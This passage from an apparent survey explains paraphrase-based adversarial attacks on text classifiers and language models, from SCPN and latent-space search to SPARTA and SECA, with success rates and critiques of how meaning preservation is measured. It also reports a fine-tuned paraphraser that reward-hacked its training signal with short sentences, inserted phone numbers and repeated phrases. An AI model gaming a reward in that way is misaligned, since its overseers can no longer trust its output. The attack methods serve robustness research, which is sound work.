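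Iyyer and colleagues take the twenty most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M and, for the attack, pick ten of them at random. They do not try to choose a suitable template for each sentence, which would be a research problem of its own.

OpenAttack, a toolkit that includes an implementation of SCPN, lists ten default templates. Several are ordinary sentences, some of which open with a prepositional phrase, an adverb or a subordinate clause. Others are a pair of clauses joined by a conjunction, a sentence fragment, a lone noun phrase and a question that opens with a word such as "when". Some outputs are bound to be nonsense, because a long film review will not fit into a noun phrase.

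Two filters remove the worst paraphrases. A paraphrase must have an n-gram overlap (shared words or short sequences of words) of at least 0.5 with the original and a similarity score of at least 0.7. The researchers set both thresholds after looking at the effects of different values.

The similarity score comes from Wieting and Gimpel's sentence vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To train the vectors, Wieting and Gimpel minimise

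max(0, 0.4 − cos(s, s′) + cos(s, t))

Here s and s′ are paraphrases, and t is the sentence most similar to s among the other pairs in the batch. The loss is zero once s is closer to s′ than to t by at least 0.4.

This filter is good at catching a change of topic but can miss errors that SCPN is likely to make. The vectors are averages over a sentence's words and three-character sequences, so word order hardly affects them. "The critic loved the film and hated the book" would have almost the same vector as "The critic hated the film and loved the book". SCPN is particularly likely to make such mistakes because it is designed to rearrange sentences. Dropping "not" from a long sentence also barely changes its average. And the vectors were learned from the same noisy pairs as SCPN, so the filter may miss the same losses of meaning that SCPN learned to produce.

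### Are the outputs paraphrases?

Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN with back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back without controlling its structure. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 pairs of original and output sentences that had passed the filters and had different templates.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
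| SCPN with full parses | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| SCPN with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

The differences are too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Syntactic control seems to reduce quality little, if at all, and templates work about as well as full parses. But none of the systems produces high-quality paraphrases. Even after filtering, nearly a fifth of the outputs were not paraphrases, and roughly another fifth were ungrammatical.

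The researchers also parsed the outputs and compared the top two levels of each parse with the target, to test whether the outputs had the requested structure. SCPN's outputs matched 64.5% of the time when it received the gold parse (the parse of the real paraphrase in the corpus) and 51.6% of the time when it received a parse from the parse generator. Back-translation, which has no access to the target, matched 11.1% of the time. These figures slightly understate how well SCPN follows the target, because many of the mismatches involve a single phrase.

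The parse generator's parses fit the template 99.9% of the time, so this step is not what breaks the template. The problem is lower in the tree, where a generated parse may have phrases missing or in a different order from the gold parse. A gold parse comes from an existing sentence that expresses the same content, so it probably has a place for each word SCPN needs, while a generated parse may not.

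Exact control of syntax has remained difficult for much larger models. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) asked models for new sentences with a given parse, which is easier than paraphrasing because there is no meaning to preserve. Given a structure that "There is always a chance" would fit, GPT-4 wrote a sentence with an extra adjective. Llama 3 8B's F1 score for matching the target parse was about 35, and it rose to about 93 when a parser guided the model's word choices during generation.

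### When the template doesn't fit

SCPN's failures show how changing a sentence's structure can change its meaning. The paper gives several rewrites of "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes".

| Template | Output |
|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, then main clause | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
| Quotation, then speaker | "you seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes." you said. |
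| Question with a modal verb | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |
| Noun phrase, preposition, two more noun phrases, verb phrase | look at the time the thief comes. |

The paper counts only the last of these as a failure, but the question isn't a paraphrase either. The original makes a claim about the listener, whereas the question is about whether the speaker can obtain a burglar. The quotation adds an act of speaking. Even the best of the four replaces "seem to be" with a prediction.

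Other templates have too few places for everything in the sentence. In one source sentence, the speaker asks for water, says that their lips are dry and promises to try to tell the listener something. The template has only two clauses, so SCPN's output, "give me some water, my lips are dry", omits the promise. In another, a character called Grishanov thinks that Zacharias did not deserve to die. A parsing error led to an inaccurate template, and the output leaves out "grishanov thought". Grishanov's opinion becomes a statement of fact, and the "he" in the next clause, which could have meant Grishanov, now appears to mean Zacharias.

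Smaller losses of meaning are easier to miss. Iyyer's lecture lists four example paraphrases of "Usually you require inventory only when you plan to sell your assets". Three of them drop "only", including "When you plan to sell your assets, you usually require inventory". The original implies that people who aren't planning a sale usually don't need an inventory, but this paraphrase doesn't.

Whether a loss like this changes the correct label depends on the task. A film review can often lose a clause and keep its label, but in textual entailment the label depends on exactly what each sentence asserts, so dropping a single detail can change it.

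### The attack

Iyyer and colleagues attacked classifiers for two tasks. The first task was to label sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), many of them long and complicated, as positive or negative. The second was to judge entailment between pairs of short, simple sentences from the SICK dataset, and here they reworded only the first sentence of each pair. They gave SCPN ten templates for each sentence and, for comparison, took the ten most probable outputs of back-translation.

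To measure validity, they chose 100 adversaries for each method and dataset and had three crowd workers label each one.

| Dataset | Method | Broken rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

SCPN broke about twice as many SST examples as back-translation did, and about two thirds more SICK examples. The broken rate is a share of all examples, including those the classifier originally got wrong. The classifier's accuracy on the SST test set was 83.1%, so if it was about as accurate on the attacked sentences, SCPN broke roughly half of those the classifier had originally got right.

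This is a worst-case result. If the classifier's errors on the ten paraphrases were independent, an error rate of only 7% per paraphrase would produce it. The real average is probably higher, because the filters reject some of the ten and because a sentence with one paraphrase that fools the classifier is likely to have others.

Part of SCPN's advantage may come from variety rather than syntax itself. The ten most probable translations of a sentence tend to be similar, so they give the classifier fewer chances to fail. Each of SCPN's templates forces a different structure. The researchers tried to make back-translation more varied by changing how it searches for outputs, but crowd workers judged that 49% of the results were not paraphrases.

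SCPN mostly creates adversaries by moving phrases around, whereas back-translation keeps the structure and swaps words. One successful back-translation adversary changes "frailty" to "weakness" and "ruthlessness" to "recklessness". Iyyer and colleagues call it alarming that such simple substitutions could break a fifth of the examples in each dataset.

The validity figures are weaker evidence than the broken rates. With 100 adversaries per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is around six points, so SCPN's nine-point lead on SST could be partly luck, and its three-point deficit on SICK is almost no evidence of a real difference. A fair conclusion is that a similar share of each method's adversaries preserve the label, and that SCPN produces many more adversaries.

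Roughly a quarter of SCPN's adversaries failed the test, but paraphrasing did not cause all of these failures, because people also disagree with the official labels of unaltered sentences. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested screened crowd workers on unaltered sentences from the same film-review data, and on average their answers matched the official label 89.2% of the time. If Iyyer and colleagues' workers were about as accurate, this ordinary disagreement could account for nearly half of the failures on SST.

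The way adversaries are selected creates a bias in the opposite direction. As with the latent search, a paraphrase that changes the correct label still counts as a success when the classifier rightly changes its answer. Faulty paraphrases are therefore likely to be more common among the adversaries than among SCPN's outputs in general, and the broken rate alone overstates how often the classifier made a mistake.

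### The classifiers of 2018

The target models were bidirectional LSTMs, a simple design even then, trained on a fairly small dataset for each task. Larger models pretrained on huge amounts of general text soon replaced them. The large version of BERT, released later in 2018, classifies about 93% of the film-review sentences correctly.

Newer classifiers were more accurate but still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues ran the published SCPN models against BERT and its successor RoBERTa, and on average the attack changed 65% of the film-review predictions that had been correct. Only after the attack did they check the adversaries, keeping those that fooled all of their test models, ranked among the most similar to their originals, and had at least four of five annotators agree on the original label. This reduced the rate to 7%, but because of the other criteria, that figure does not measure how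 many adversaries kept their meaning.

Syntactic changes have a small average effect on more recent language models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and gave them to 23 models. Changing the sentence structure lowered accuracy by 1.64 percentage points on average, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 7.72. Each question had one syntactic rewording, so these are average-case results. They can't be compared directly with the 41.8% that SCPN reached with ten attempts per sentence on a different task.

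### Retraining on paraphrases

An obvious remedy for a classifier that fails on unfamiliar structures is to train it on more of them. Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the training sentences with the same templates as in the attack, added the paraphrases to the training data and retrained the classifiers.

| Dataset | Paraphrases from | Broken rate before | Broken rate after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
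|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

Each broken rate is measured on paraphrases from the same method that supplied the extra training data. Training on SCPN's paraphrases cut the broken rate by a quarter on SST and by about two fifths on SICK, and test accuracy barely changed. That is a good result for a procedure so crude that some of the added sentences must have had the wrong label, since SCPN sometimes loses the words that determine it. These errors did no visible harm. Back-translation helped on SICK but not on SST, perhaps because its paraphrases rarely have a new structure.

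The main limitation is that the retrained classifiers were tested on the same templates they had trained on. They may have become better at handling syntactic variation in general, or may only have adapted to those ten templates and to SCPN's quirks, such as frequent openings like "by the way, you know". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a larger set of templates, chosen to suit the task. A stricter test would hold some templates back from training and use only those in the attack.

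The procedure also leaves much of the problem in place. After retraining, at least one of the ten paraphrases still broke the original example in nearly a third of SST cases.

### Sampling without feedback

SCPN produces the same ten paraphrases whichever classifier is under attack, because it does not use the classifier's output. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, call this a blind attack. They contrast it with decision-based attacks, which use the predicted labels to guide the search, and score-based attacks, which also use the probability of each label. Zhao and colleagues' latent search is decision-based, because each predicted label determines where it searches next.

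SCPN's adversaries are therefore ordinary samples that the classifier happened to get wrong. An optimised attack would use the classifier's errors and near-errors to choose each new rewording. Iyyer and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest that a signal from the classifier could guide the choice of template.

Feedback seems to help. Moraffah and Liu attacked BERT classifiers with several methods, including SCPN and two versions of MAYA, one that used only labels and one that used probabilities. On a set of news articles, the label version of MAYA changed 71.3% of the correct predictions, the probability version changed 75.2%, and SCPN changed 63.4%. On long film reviews, the figures were 49.8%, 54.7% and 38.2%. The gap between the two versions of MAYA is better evidence than the gap between MAYA and SCPN, because SCPN also generates sentences differently.

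Later users often add a selection step that the original SCPN attack lacks. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) reports finding no rule for choosing a template in the SCPN paper or its code. The researchers therefore queried the target model with every paraphrase and kept the one that scored highest for confusing the model and for mutual implication with the original sentence. OpenAttack's version generates all the paraphrases, runs the classifier on them and returns the first one that succeeds. Its attack code contains neither the overlap filter nor the similarity filter, so it can return a sentence that the 2018 experiment would have discarded. Success rates reported for SCPN may come from rather different attacks.

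A blind attack has some advantages for measuring robustness. Researchers can give the same paraphrases to any number of classifiers, or to one classifier before and after retraining, so any difference in the broken rate must come from the classifiers. The attack also stops after a fixed number of attempts, unlike the latent search, so a perfect classifier would appear to fail only where one of the ten paraphrases had changed the correct label.

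The disadvantage is that a classifier could handle all ten paraphrases correctly and still fail on another. A sentence can be reworded in countless ways, and SCPN tries only a handful of common structures, without checking which ones the classifier tends to get wrong.

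## What replaced the first generators?

Zhao and colleagues' latent search uses feedback from the classifier but is not trained on paraphrases, while SCPN is trained on paraphrases but does not use the classifier's feedback. Researchers have since replaced nearly every part of both designs, and the latest methods combine feedback from the target model with an explicit check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

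### Why GANs for text declined

Most language models are trained by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability the model gives to each actual next word in real text. When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier words, which may contain mistakes absent from its training text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. GANs looked like a remedy because their generators are trained on their own output, and many GANs for text appeared from 2017 onwards.

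*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found a flaw in the evidence for text GANs. Most of the papers had measured only the quality of the sentences, and a generator that repeats one good sentence forever gets a perfect score on such a test. GANs are prone to such repetition. A model trained by maximum likelihood can also trade variety for quality if its temperature is lowered. Temperature is a setting that divides the scores of the candidate words before the model turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As the temperature falls, it picks the most likely words more often, and at 0 it always produces the same text.

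Caccia and colleagues tested this on artificial data from a known network, which let them measure quality exactly. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, where lower is better. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, worse than all four, but lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, which beat every GAN. The researchers then ran the models at a range of temperatures to compare their quality at equal levels of variety. The likelihood-trained model had better quality at every level, even though the researchers had given their own GAN six times as many tuning trials.

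These GANs generate words, whereas the GAN in Zhao and colleagues' attack generates codes for an autoencoder, so the result is only indirect evidence about that attack. But the result removed the main reason to expect GANs to become the best text generators.

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, offer a theoretical explanation. Take a very simple model that picks each word independently, and suppose a critic finds that "the" is more common in real text than in the model's output. Raising the probability of "the" removes the difference. If this continues for every word, the model ends up with the word frequencies of real text, which maximum likelihood would have found by counting. The same holds for any model of the form q(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢfᵢ(x)), where each fᵢ is a feature of the text and θᵢ is its weight. If p is the distribution of real text, then

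∂KL(p‖q)/∂θᵢ = E_q[fᵢ] − E_p[fᵢ]

The left side is the gradient that maximum likelihood follows. The right side is the difference in feature fᵢ between artificial and real text, which a critic would use to tell them apart. When one side is zero, so is the other, so a GAN that converged within this family would reach the same model with more difficulty. A GAN's big advantage is that it doesn't need likelihoods, which can be difficult to calculate for images. They are easy to calculate for text, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words.

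GANs for text did improve. *InitialGAN* (2022) describes its model as the first text GAN to outperform maximum likelihood without any pretraining, but also lists slow training as a serious limitation. The generator needs its own earlier words as input even during training, so it can't process a whole sentence in parallel as a transformer does. By then, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note, the breakthrough in text generation had come from very large transformers trained by maximum likelihood.

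### Variational autoencoders

A latent search doesn't need a GAN. It needs a continuous space, a decoder and a way to find the vector for a given sentence. A variational autoencoder (VAE) supplies all of these, and its encoder takes over the job of the inverter. For each sentence, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single point, and the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from a random sample:

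z = μ + σ ∘ ε

Here ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and ∘ multiplies the vectors element by element. Because the noise shifts the sample, the decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from a whole neighbourhood of points. A second term in the loss pulls the codes of all sentences towards a standard normal distribution, which leaves fewer gaps between them. A small step is then more likely to give a sensible sentence, but that sentence may not be a paraphrase, because VAEs still train on single sentences.

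In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE to produce adversaries directly. They added two terms to its usual loss. One is an adversarial term that falls when a film-review classifier gives the wrong label. The other comes from a set of discriminators, one for each class, that learn to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones, as in a GAN. Training needs the classifier's gradients, but afterwards the VAE produces an adversary in about 0.014 seconds without querying the classifier.

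When the VAE started from existing reviews, it fooled the classifier on 87.1% of one dataset and 92.8% of another. One published example changes "read the novel" to "love the book" in a review that still ends by saying the film is bad. The correct label is still negative, but the sentences aren't equivalent, and the added "love" makes the classifier's switch to "positive" less surprising.

The VAE can also write a review from scratch, given only the class it should belong to. These reviews have no original, so they can't be paraphrase adversaries, but Ren and colleagues used them to test the discriminators. On the first dataset, 90.2% of the generated reviews fooled the classifier, and people agreed with the intended class for 75% of a sample of 100. Without the discriminators, the success rate rose slightly to 94.1% but agreement fell to 15%, so judging by success rate alone would have favored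 the worse version. The easiest way to make a classifier call a "positive" review negative is to add a word like "bad", which makes the review negative for people too.

Moraffah and Liu returned to searching separately for each sentence. Their attack, S2B2, uses OPTIMUS, a large VAE made from two pretrained language models, and it searches with the probability of each label instead of the label alone. If a rewording lowers the probability of the correct label from 95% to 70%, Zhao and colleagues' search can't detect the change, because the predicted label is the same. S2B2 counts it as progress. The search minimises

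max(0, log F_y(x′) − log F_i(x′)) + λD(x, x′)

F_y is the probability of the correct label and F_i is the probability of the most likely wrong label, so the first term reaches zero once the wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one. D measures how dissimilar the two sentences are, using vectors for each word in context. In each round, S2B2 draws 20 perturbations from a normal distribution, decodes and scores the results, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards the perturbations that scored better. With 50 rounds, it uses at most 1,000 queries.

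Against a BERT classifier, the attacks had these success rates:

| Attack | News articles | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2 | 81.2% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| Latent search with a GAN | 70.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| SCPN | 63.4% | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| SynPG | 66.8% | 35.1% | 45.1% |

Moraffah and Liu also ran the VAE with only the predicted labels as feedback, as in the GAN attack, and with no penalty for dissimilarity. This version succeeded on 75.4% of the news articles and 45.9% of the film reviews. So the better latent space accounts for about half of the improvement over the GAN on news but very little of it on film reviews, where most of the gain comes from the stronger search. The VAE's adversaries were also somewhat more similar to their originals. Moraffah and Liu suspect that the GAN's latent space is unstable, so that a small step can change the meaning drastically.

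An autoencoder can lose a text's meaning before any attack. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, encode a news article, move its vector one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and decode the result. They trained the encoder and decoder together with a news topic classifier to organise the latent space. The reconstructions keep the topic and little else. Even with no attack applied, a report on American cyclists at the Athens Olympics is decoded as a report on Australian cricketers in India. An adversary decoded from that vector may be fluent, but it is not a paraphrase of the original.

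### SPARTA

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) starts from a much better autoencoder, SONAR, which has about a billion weights and turns sentences in many languages into vectors of 768 numbers. SONAR is trained to translate sentences as well as reconstruct them, and to bring each sentence's vector close to that of its translation. Since translations mean roughly the same thing, this training gives SONAR the information about meaning that Zhao and colleagues' networks lacked. If two English sentences have the same French translation, for example, training pulls their vectors towards the same point.

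SONAR reconstructs text well but not perfectly. It scored 0.72 on a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 and 0.02 for two other autoencoders. Paraphrases of the same query also form recognisable clusters in its latent space, though less clearly for long sentences. One of the 768 numbers in each latent vector has a correlation of −0.96 with sentence length, so a much shorter paraphrase lies farther from the original even if it means the same thing.

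Zinkovich and colleagues published the method at the EACL conference in March 2026. It attacks reasoning segmentation models, which take an image and an indirect query, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and mark the pixels that show the answer. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's mask and the correct mask divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

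The attack treats the choice of a vector as a problem for reinforcement learning:

1. SONAR encodes the query as a vector z₀. The attack centres a normal distribution on z₀, with a mean μ and a separate spread for each number in the vector.
2. It draws 32 vectors from this distribution, decodes them into sentences and gives each sentence to the segmentation model with the image.
3. Each vector earns a reward of −IoU, so the worst masks earn the highest rewards.
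4. The attack shifts the distribution towards vectors that did better than expected, and draws again.

"Expected" has an exact meaning here. A small network predicts the reward, and the advantage A is the actual reward minus the prediction, rescaled across the batch. The update uses a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

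The ratio ρ is a vector's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For a vector with a positive advantage, raising ρ improves the attack's objective only until ρ reaches 1.2, so a few lucky samples can't move the distribution far in one update.

A similarity penalty, λ‖μ − z₀‖², keeps the mean near the original query. Zinkovich and colleagues set λ to 50,000, so moving the mean by 0.01 adds 5 to the loss. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' search, SPARTA stops after a fixed number of iterations and may find no adversary.

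A short distance doesn't guarantee the same meaning, even in SONAR's space, so the researchers check the sentences after the search. They discard every sentence that fails to lower the IoU, then use a language model to judge which of the rest are valid paraphrases. They keep the valid one that lowers the IoU the most. In a validation test, people rejected about a third of the paraphrases the model had accepted.

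The main comparison is with Qwen3-32B, a language model prompted only to paraphrase the query. The table shows the share of queries for which each method found an accepted paraphrase that lowered the IoU by at least 10% of its original value.

| Target model | LLMSeg-40k: plain paraphraser | LLMSeg-40k: SPARTA | ReasonSeg: plain paraphraser | ReasonSeg: SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 25.1% | 42.4% | 24.9% | 40.8% |
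| LISA-explanatory 7B | 21.0% | 42.5% | 24.1% | 26.9% |
| LISA 13B | 18.8% | 38.4% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| LISA-explanatory 13B | 18.5% | 40.8% | 18.8% | 32.8% |
| LISA++ 7B | 19.7% | 23.9% | 16.6% | 23.1% |
| GSVA 13B | 23.1% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 37.0% |

SPARTA wins every comparison, often by a factor of about two. But the plain paraphraser had one attempt per query, while SPARTA tested 32 candidates in every iteration. If each paraphrase had an independent 25.1% chance of success, two attempts would succeed 44% of the time, slightly more than SPARTA managed against LISA 7B on the first dataset. Two would probably not be enough in practice, because some queries are much easier to break than others and the attempts are therefore not independent. Even so, the table doesn't show how much of SPARTA's advantage comes from its search method and how much from making more attempts. A fairer baseline would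 draw hundreds of plain paraphrases per query and keep the most damaging one.

PAIR is a closer match. In this attack, Qwen3-32B gets the IoU of its last paraphrase and writes a new one, for ten rounds. SPARTA usually beat it too, but PAIR did better against LISA++ on ReasonSeg, scoring 31.8% to SPARTA's 23.1%.

An attack can also count as a success when its effect is fairly mild. A fall in IoU from 0.80 to 0.72 meets the 10% threshold, and many users would not notice it. Averaged over all possible thresholds, SPARTA's success rate exceeded that of the strongest baseline by about 84% on LLMSeg-40k and 29% on ReasonSeg, so its advantage doesn't depend on counting small drops. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that some of SPARTA's sentences may seem unnatural, which they attribute to the limits of current autoencoders.

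### New sources of syntactic variety

Successors to SCPN addressed a different problem, how to get training data with enough variety. SCPN needed tens of millions of machine-made paraphrase pairs, which don't exist for every language or subject. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) introduces SynPG, which trains on ordinary sentences instead of pairs. One encoder receives a sentence's words without their order, another receives its parse, and a decoder learns to reproduce the sentence from the two. To paraphrase, a user keeps the words and supplies a different parse.

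Removing the word order is essential. When Huang and Chang left it in, the network could copy the input without using the parse. Its outputs matched the target sentence's template 33.5% of the time, no better than returning the input unchanged, while SynPG's outputs matched it 71.0% of the time. During training, Huang and Chang also deleted each word with a probability of 0.4, so that the network would learn to fill gaps and wouldn't always reuse the original words.

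SynPG receives identical inputs for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" because the two sentences contain the same words and have the same parse. Huang and Chang acknowledge that order affects meaning, and rely on the decoder having learned which arrangements are likely. That works for "She ate the apple" but not when more than one arrangement is plausible.

SynPG is not clearly better than SCPN as an attack. In Moraffah and Liu's tests against BERT, it did slightly better on news articles and slightly worse on both kinds of review, and its adversaries were less fluent and less similar to the originals. Its advantage is that it can be trained where paraphrase pairs are scarce. Huang and Chang also report that adding SynPG's paraphrases to a classifier's training data makes the classifier more robust to SCPN's attack.

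AESOP, a 2021 system built on a pretrained language model, replaces SCPN's fixed templates with a target parse chosen to suit the source sentence. It retrieves this parse by looking up which structures tended to be paired with similar source structures in its training data, so a two-clause sentence is less likely to end up in a template with room for only one clause. Its developers used the paraphrases as extra training data and reported better robustness to syntactic changes on two classification tasks.

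Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *ParaAMR*, returned to paraphrase pairs but made them differently. They translated each sentence into an abstract meaning representation (AMR) instead of Czech. An AMR is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are the relations between them. The graph for "I know for them to approve this price, they'll need statistical documentation" includes the nodes "know", "need" and "approve". Its focus, the node for the main assertion, is "know".

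The researchers pick another node as the focus, reverse the links that pointed to it and convert the graph back into a sentence. The converter usually puts the focus near the beginning, so the structure changes, as in "They need statistical documentation to approve these prices, I know." The links change only in direction, so the new sentence should have similar content. A last filter removes sentences to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

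ParaAMR covers about 15.5 million source sentences, with nearly seven paraphrases each. Huang and colleagues found that turning a source sentence's parse into its paraphrase's took an average of 22.1 edits in ParaAMR and 13.9 in ParaNMT-50M, SCPN's training data. ParaAMR's more varied paraphrases preserved meaning almost as well. Crowd workers rated 26.5% of them as nearly equivalent to their originals, compared with 28.7% for ParaNMT-50M, and found an important difference in 26.3% of ParaAMR's paraphrases and 24.6% of ParaNMT-50M's.

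Both collections' figures are low, and using a graph does not solve the problem. In the example above, ParaAMR avoided back-translation's error of turning "price" into "award", but it turned "this price" into "these prices". AMR graphs leave out grammatical details such as number and tense, so the converter has to predict them. The researchers report that ParaAMR helps with sentence vectors, controlled paraphrasing and training classifiers on few examples. None of these uses is an attack, but the collection could provide more varied sentences for one.

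### Turning adversaries into rules

Ribeiro and colleagues instead used back-translation to find rewordings that make a model fail on many inputs. They kept the paraphrases that changed the model's prediction, extracted the few words that differed in each, and generalised the change into a rule, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. They then applied the rule to the whole dataset. A good rule changes many predictions, rarely changes the meaning and doesn't duplicate another rule.

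This makes checking much less work, since a person can approve one rule instead of thousands of sentences. A rule that makes the model fail on hundreds of questions also points to a particular weakness, whereas a single failure on "Which colour is the car?" might be an accident. However, rules allow only a narrow range of rewordings. A rule can contract "what is" to "what's", but it can't rearrange the clauses of a long sentence as SCPN does.

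### Training a paraphraser to attack

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, build feedback from the classifier into the generator itself. They take a pretrained paraphraser and fine-tune it by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = max(0, min(α, η · δ · V))

V is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives V = 0.6. The constants η and α scale and cap the reward. The factor δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every acceptability test and 0 otherwise, so a paraphrase that fools the classifier but fails a test gets no reward. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the original paraphraser.

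To pass, a paraphrase must score at least 0.8 for similarity to the original and be linguistically acceptable. An entailment model must also give a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original. Roth and colleagues added more rules after seeing reward hacking in training, in which the model finds outputs that score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model wrote very short sentences, softened reviews by adding "nonetheless" or a similar word at the end, inserted telephone numbers, repeated phrases and turned "fails to hit" into "fails to fail to hit".

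With 48 paraphrases per sentence, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. In a small human study on the financial news, every adversary from the original paraphraser kept the correct label, but only 59% of those from the fine-tuned one did. If that share held for one adversary per sentence, the fine-tuned paraphraser would genuinely succeed on around 52% of sentences, which is still much higher than 11.3% but well below 88.1%.

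A gap in the tests may explain part of the loss. They reject contradictions but don't require entailment, so a sentence that drops a clause or changes the subject slightly can pass. In another experiment, the task was to classify questions by the type of answer they call for. The fine-tuned model changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", which the paper presents as a successful attack. The two questions are similar and don't contradict each other, but the first calls for a place and the second for a method.

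### SECA

Liang and colleagues do without a specially trained generator. SECA gives the work to two general-purpose language models: a proposer that rewords a question and a checker that decides whether each rewording is equivalent to the original. The target is a third model, which answers multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers choose the wrong answer that the target finds most likely, y*, and look for the rewording x that solves

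maximise log P(y* | x), subject to SemEq(x, x₀) = 1

Here x₀ is the original question. The answer is a single letter, so the attack needs only the target's probability for that letter, and no gradients.

In an invented example, the target gives the wrong answer a probability of 4% on the original question, and the proposer writes three rewordings that change it to 3%, 9% and 20%. SECA drops the 3% version at once. The checker examines the other two and rejects the 20% version because it has changed a number in the question. The proposer then rewords the 9% version in the next round. Running the checker last saves money, because the proposer is a small, cheap model that writes many candidates and the checker is a stronger, more expensive one. SECA also varies the proposer's instructions at random, because the rewordings otherwise tend to be nearly identical.

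The test set had 347 MMLU questions that every target model originally answered correctly. An attack succeeded if the target picked a wrong option and another language model then found that the target's explanation contained a factual error or misread the question. The table shows how often an attack succeeded at least once in 30 trials.

| Target model | Original question | SECA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
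| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

These models choose their words partly at random, so they sometimes fail even on the original questions, as the middle column shows. Without an attack, the smaller Llama model got nearly half of the questions wrong at least once in 30 trials. Rewording raised the failure rate by 18 to 32 percentage points, the difference between the columns. For two commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, failures on the original questions were mostly below 10%, and SECA added at least 20 points in most subjects. SECA had less effect in subjects that depend on recalling facts, such as law, than in those that need reasoning. The successful rewordings were usually longer than the originals and had a more varied vocabulary.

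Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero, but this was guaranteed because the same checker both filtered the rewordings and measured the error. When two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions, one agreed with 77% of the pairs it had accepted as equivalent and the other with 68%, so some of SECA's successes probably changed the meaning of the question. Still, the checker tests for equivalence directly, using criteria that a person can read and dispute, whereas most earlier attacks relied on distance or similarity.

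### The methods compared

"Access" in this table means what a method needs from the target model to generate its sentences. Any attack also has to run the target model on those sentences to find out which ones succeed.

| Method | What it varies | Access | How it enforces meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search with a GAN (2017) | Latent vector | Predicted labels | Prefers nearby vectors, with no limit on distance |
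| SCPN (2018) | Parse template | None | Training on paraphrase pairs; overlap and similarity filters |
| Adversarial rules (2018) | A few words | Predictions | Automatic equivalence score; people approve each rule |
| VAE with discriminators (2020) | Latent vector and class | Gradients, in training | One discriminator per class, which protects only the label |
| SynPG (2021) | Parse | None | Reuses the source words; overlap and similarity filters |
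| AESOP (2021) | Retrieved parse | None | Training on paraphrase pairs |
| ParaAMR (2023) | Focus of a meaning graph | None | Keeps the concepts and relations in the graph |
| S2B2 (2024) | Distribution of latent vectors | Label probabilities | Penalty for dissimilar sentences |
| Fine-tuned paraphraser (2024) | Whole sentence | Label probabilities, in training | No reward for sentences that fail a test |
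| SPARTA (2025) | Distribution of latent vectors | Output masks | Penalty on distance; language-model judge afterwards |
| SECA (2025) | Whole question | Probability of a wrong answer | Language-model checker during the search |

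## How often does the reworded sentence really mean the same thing?

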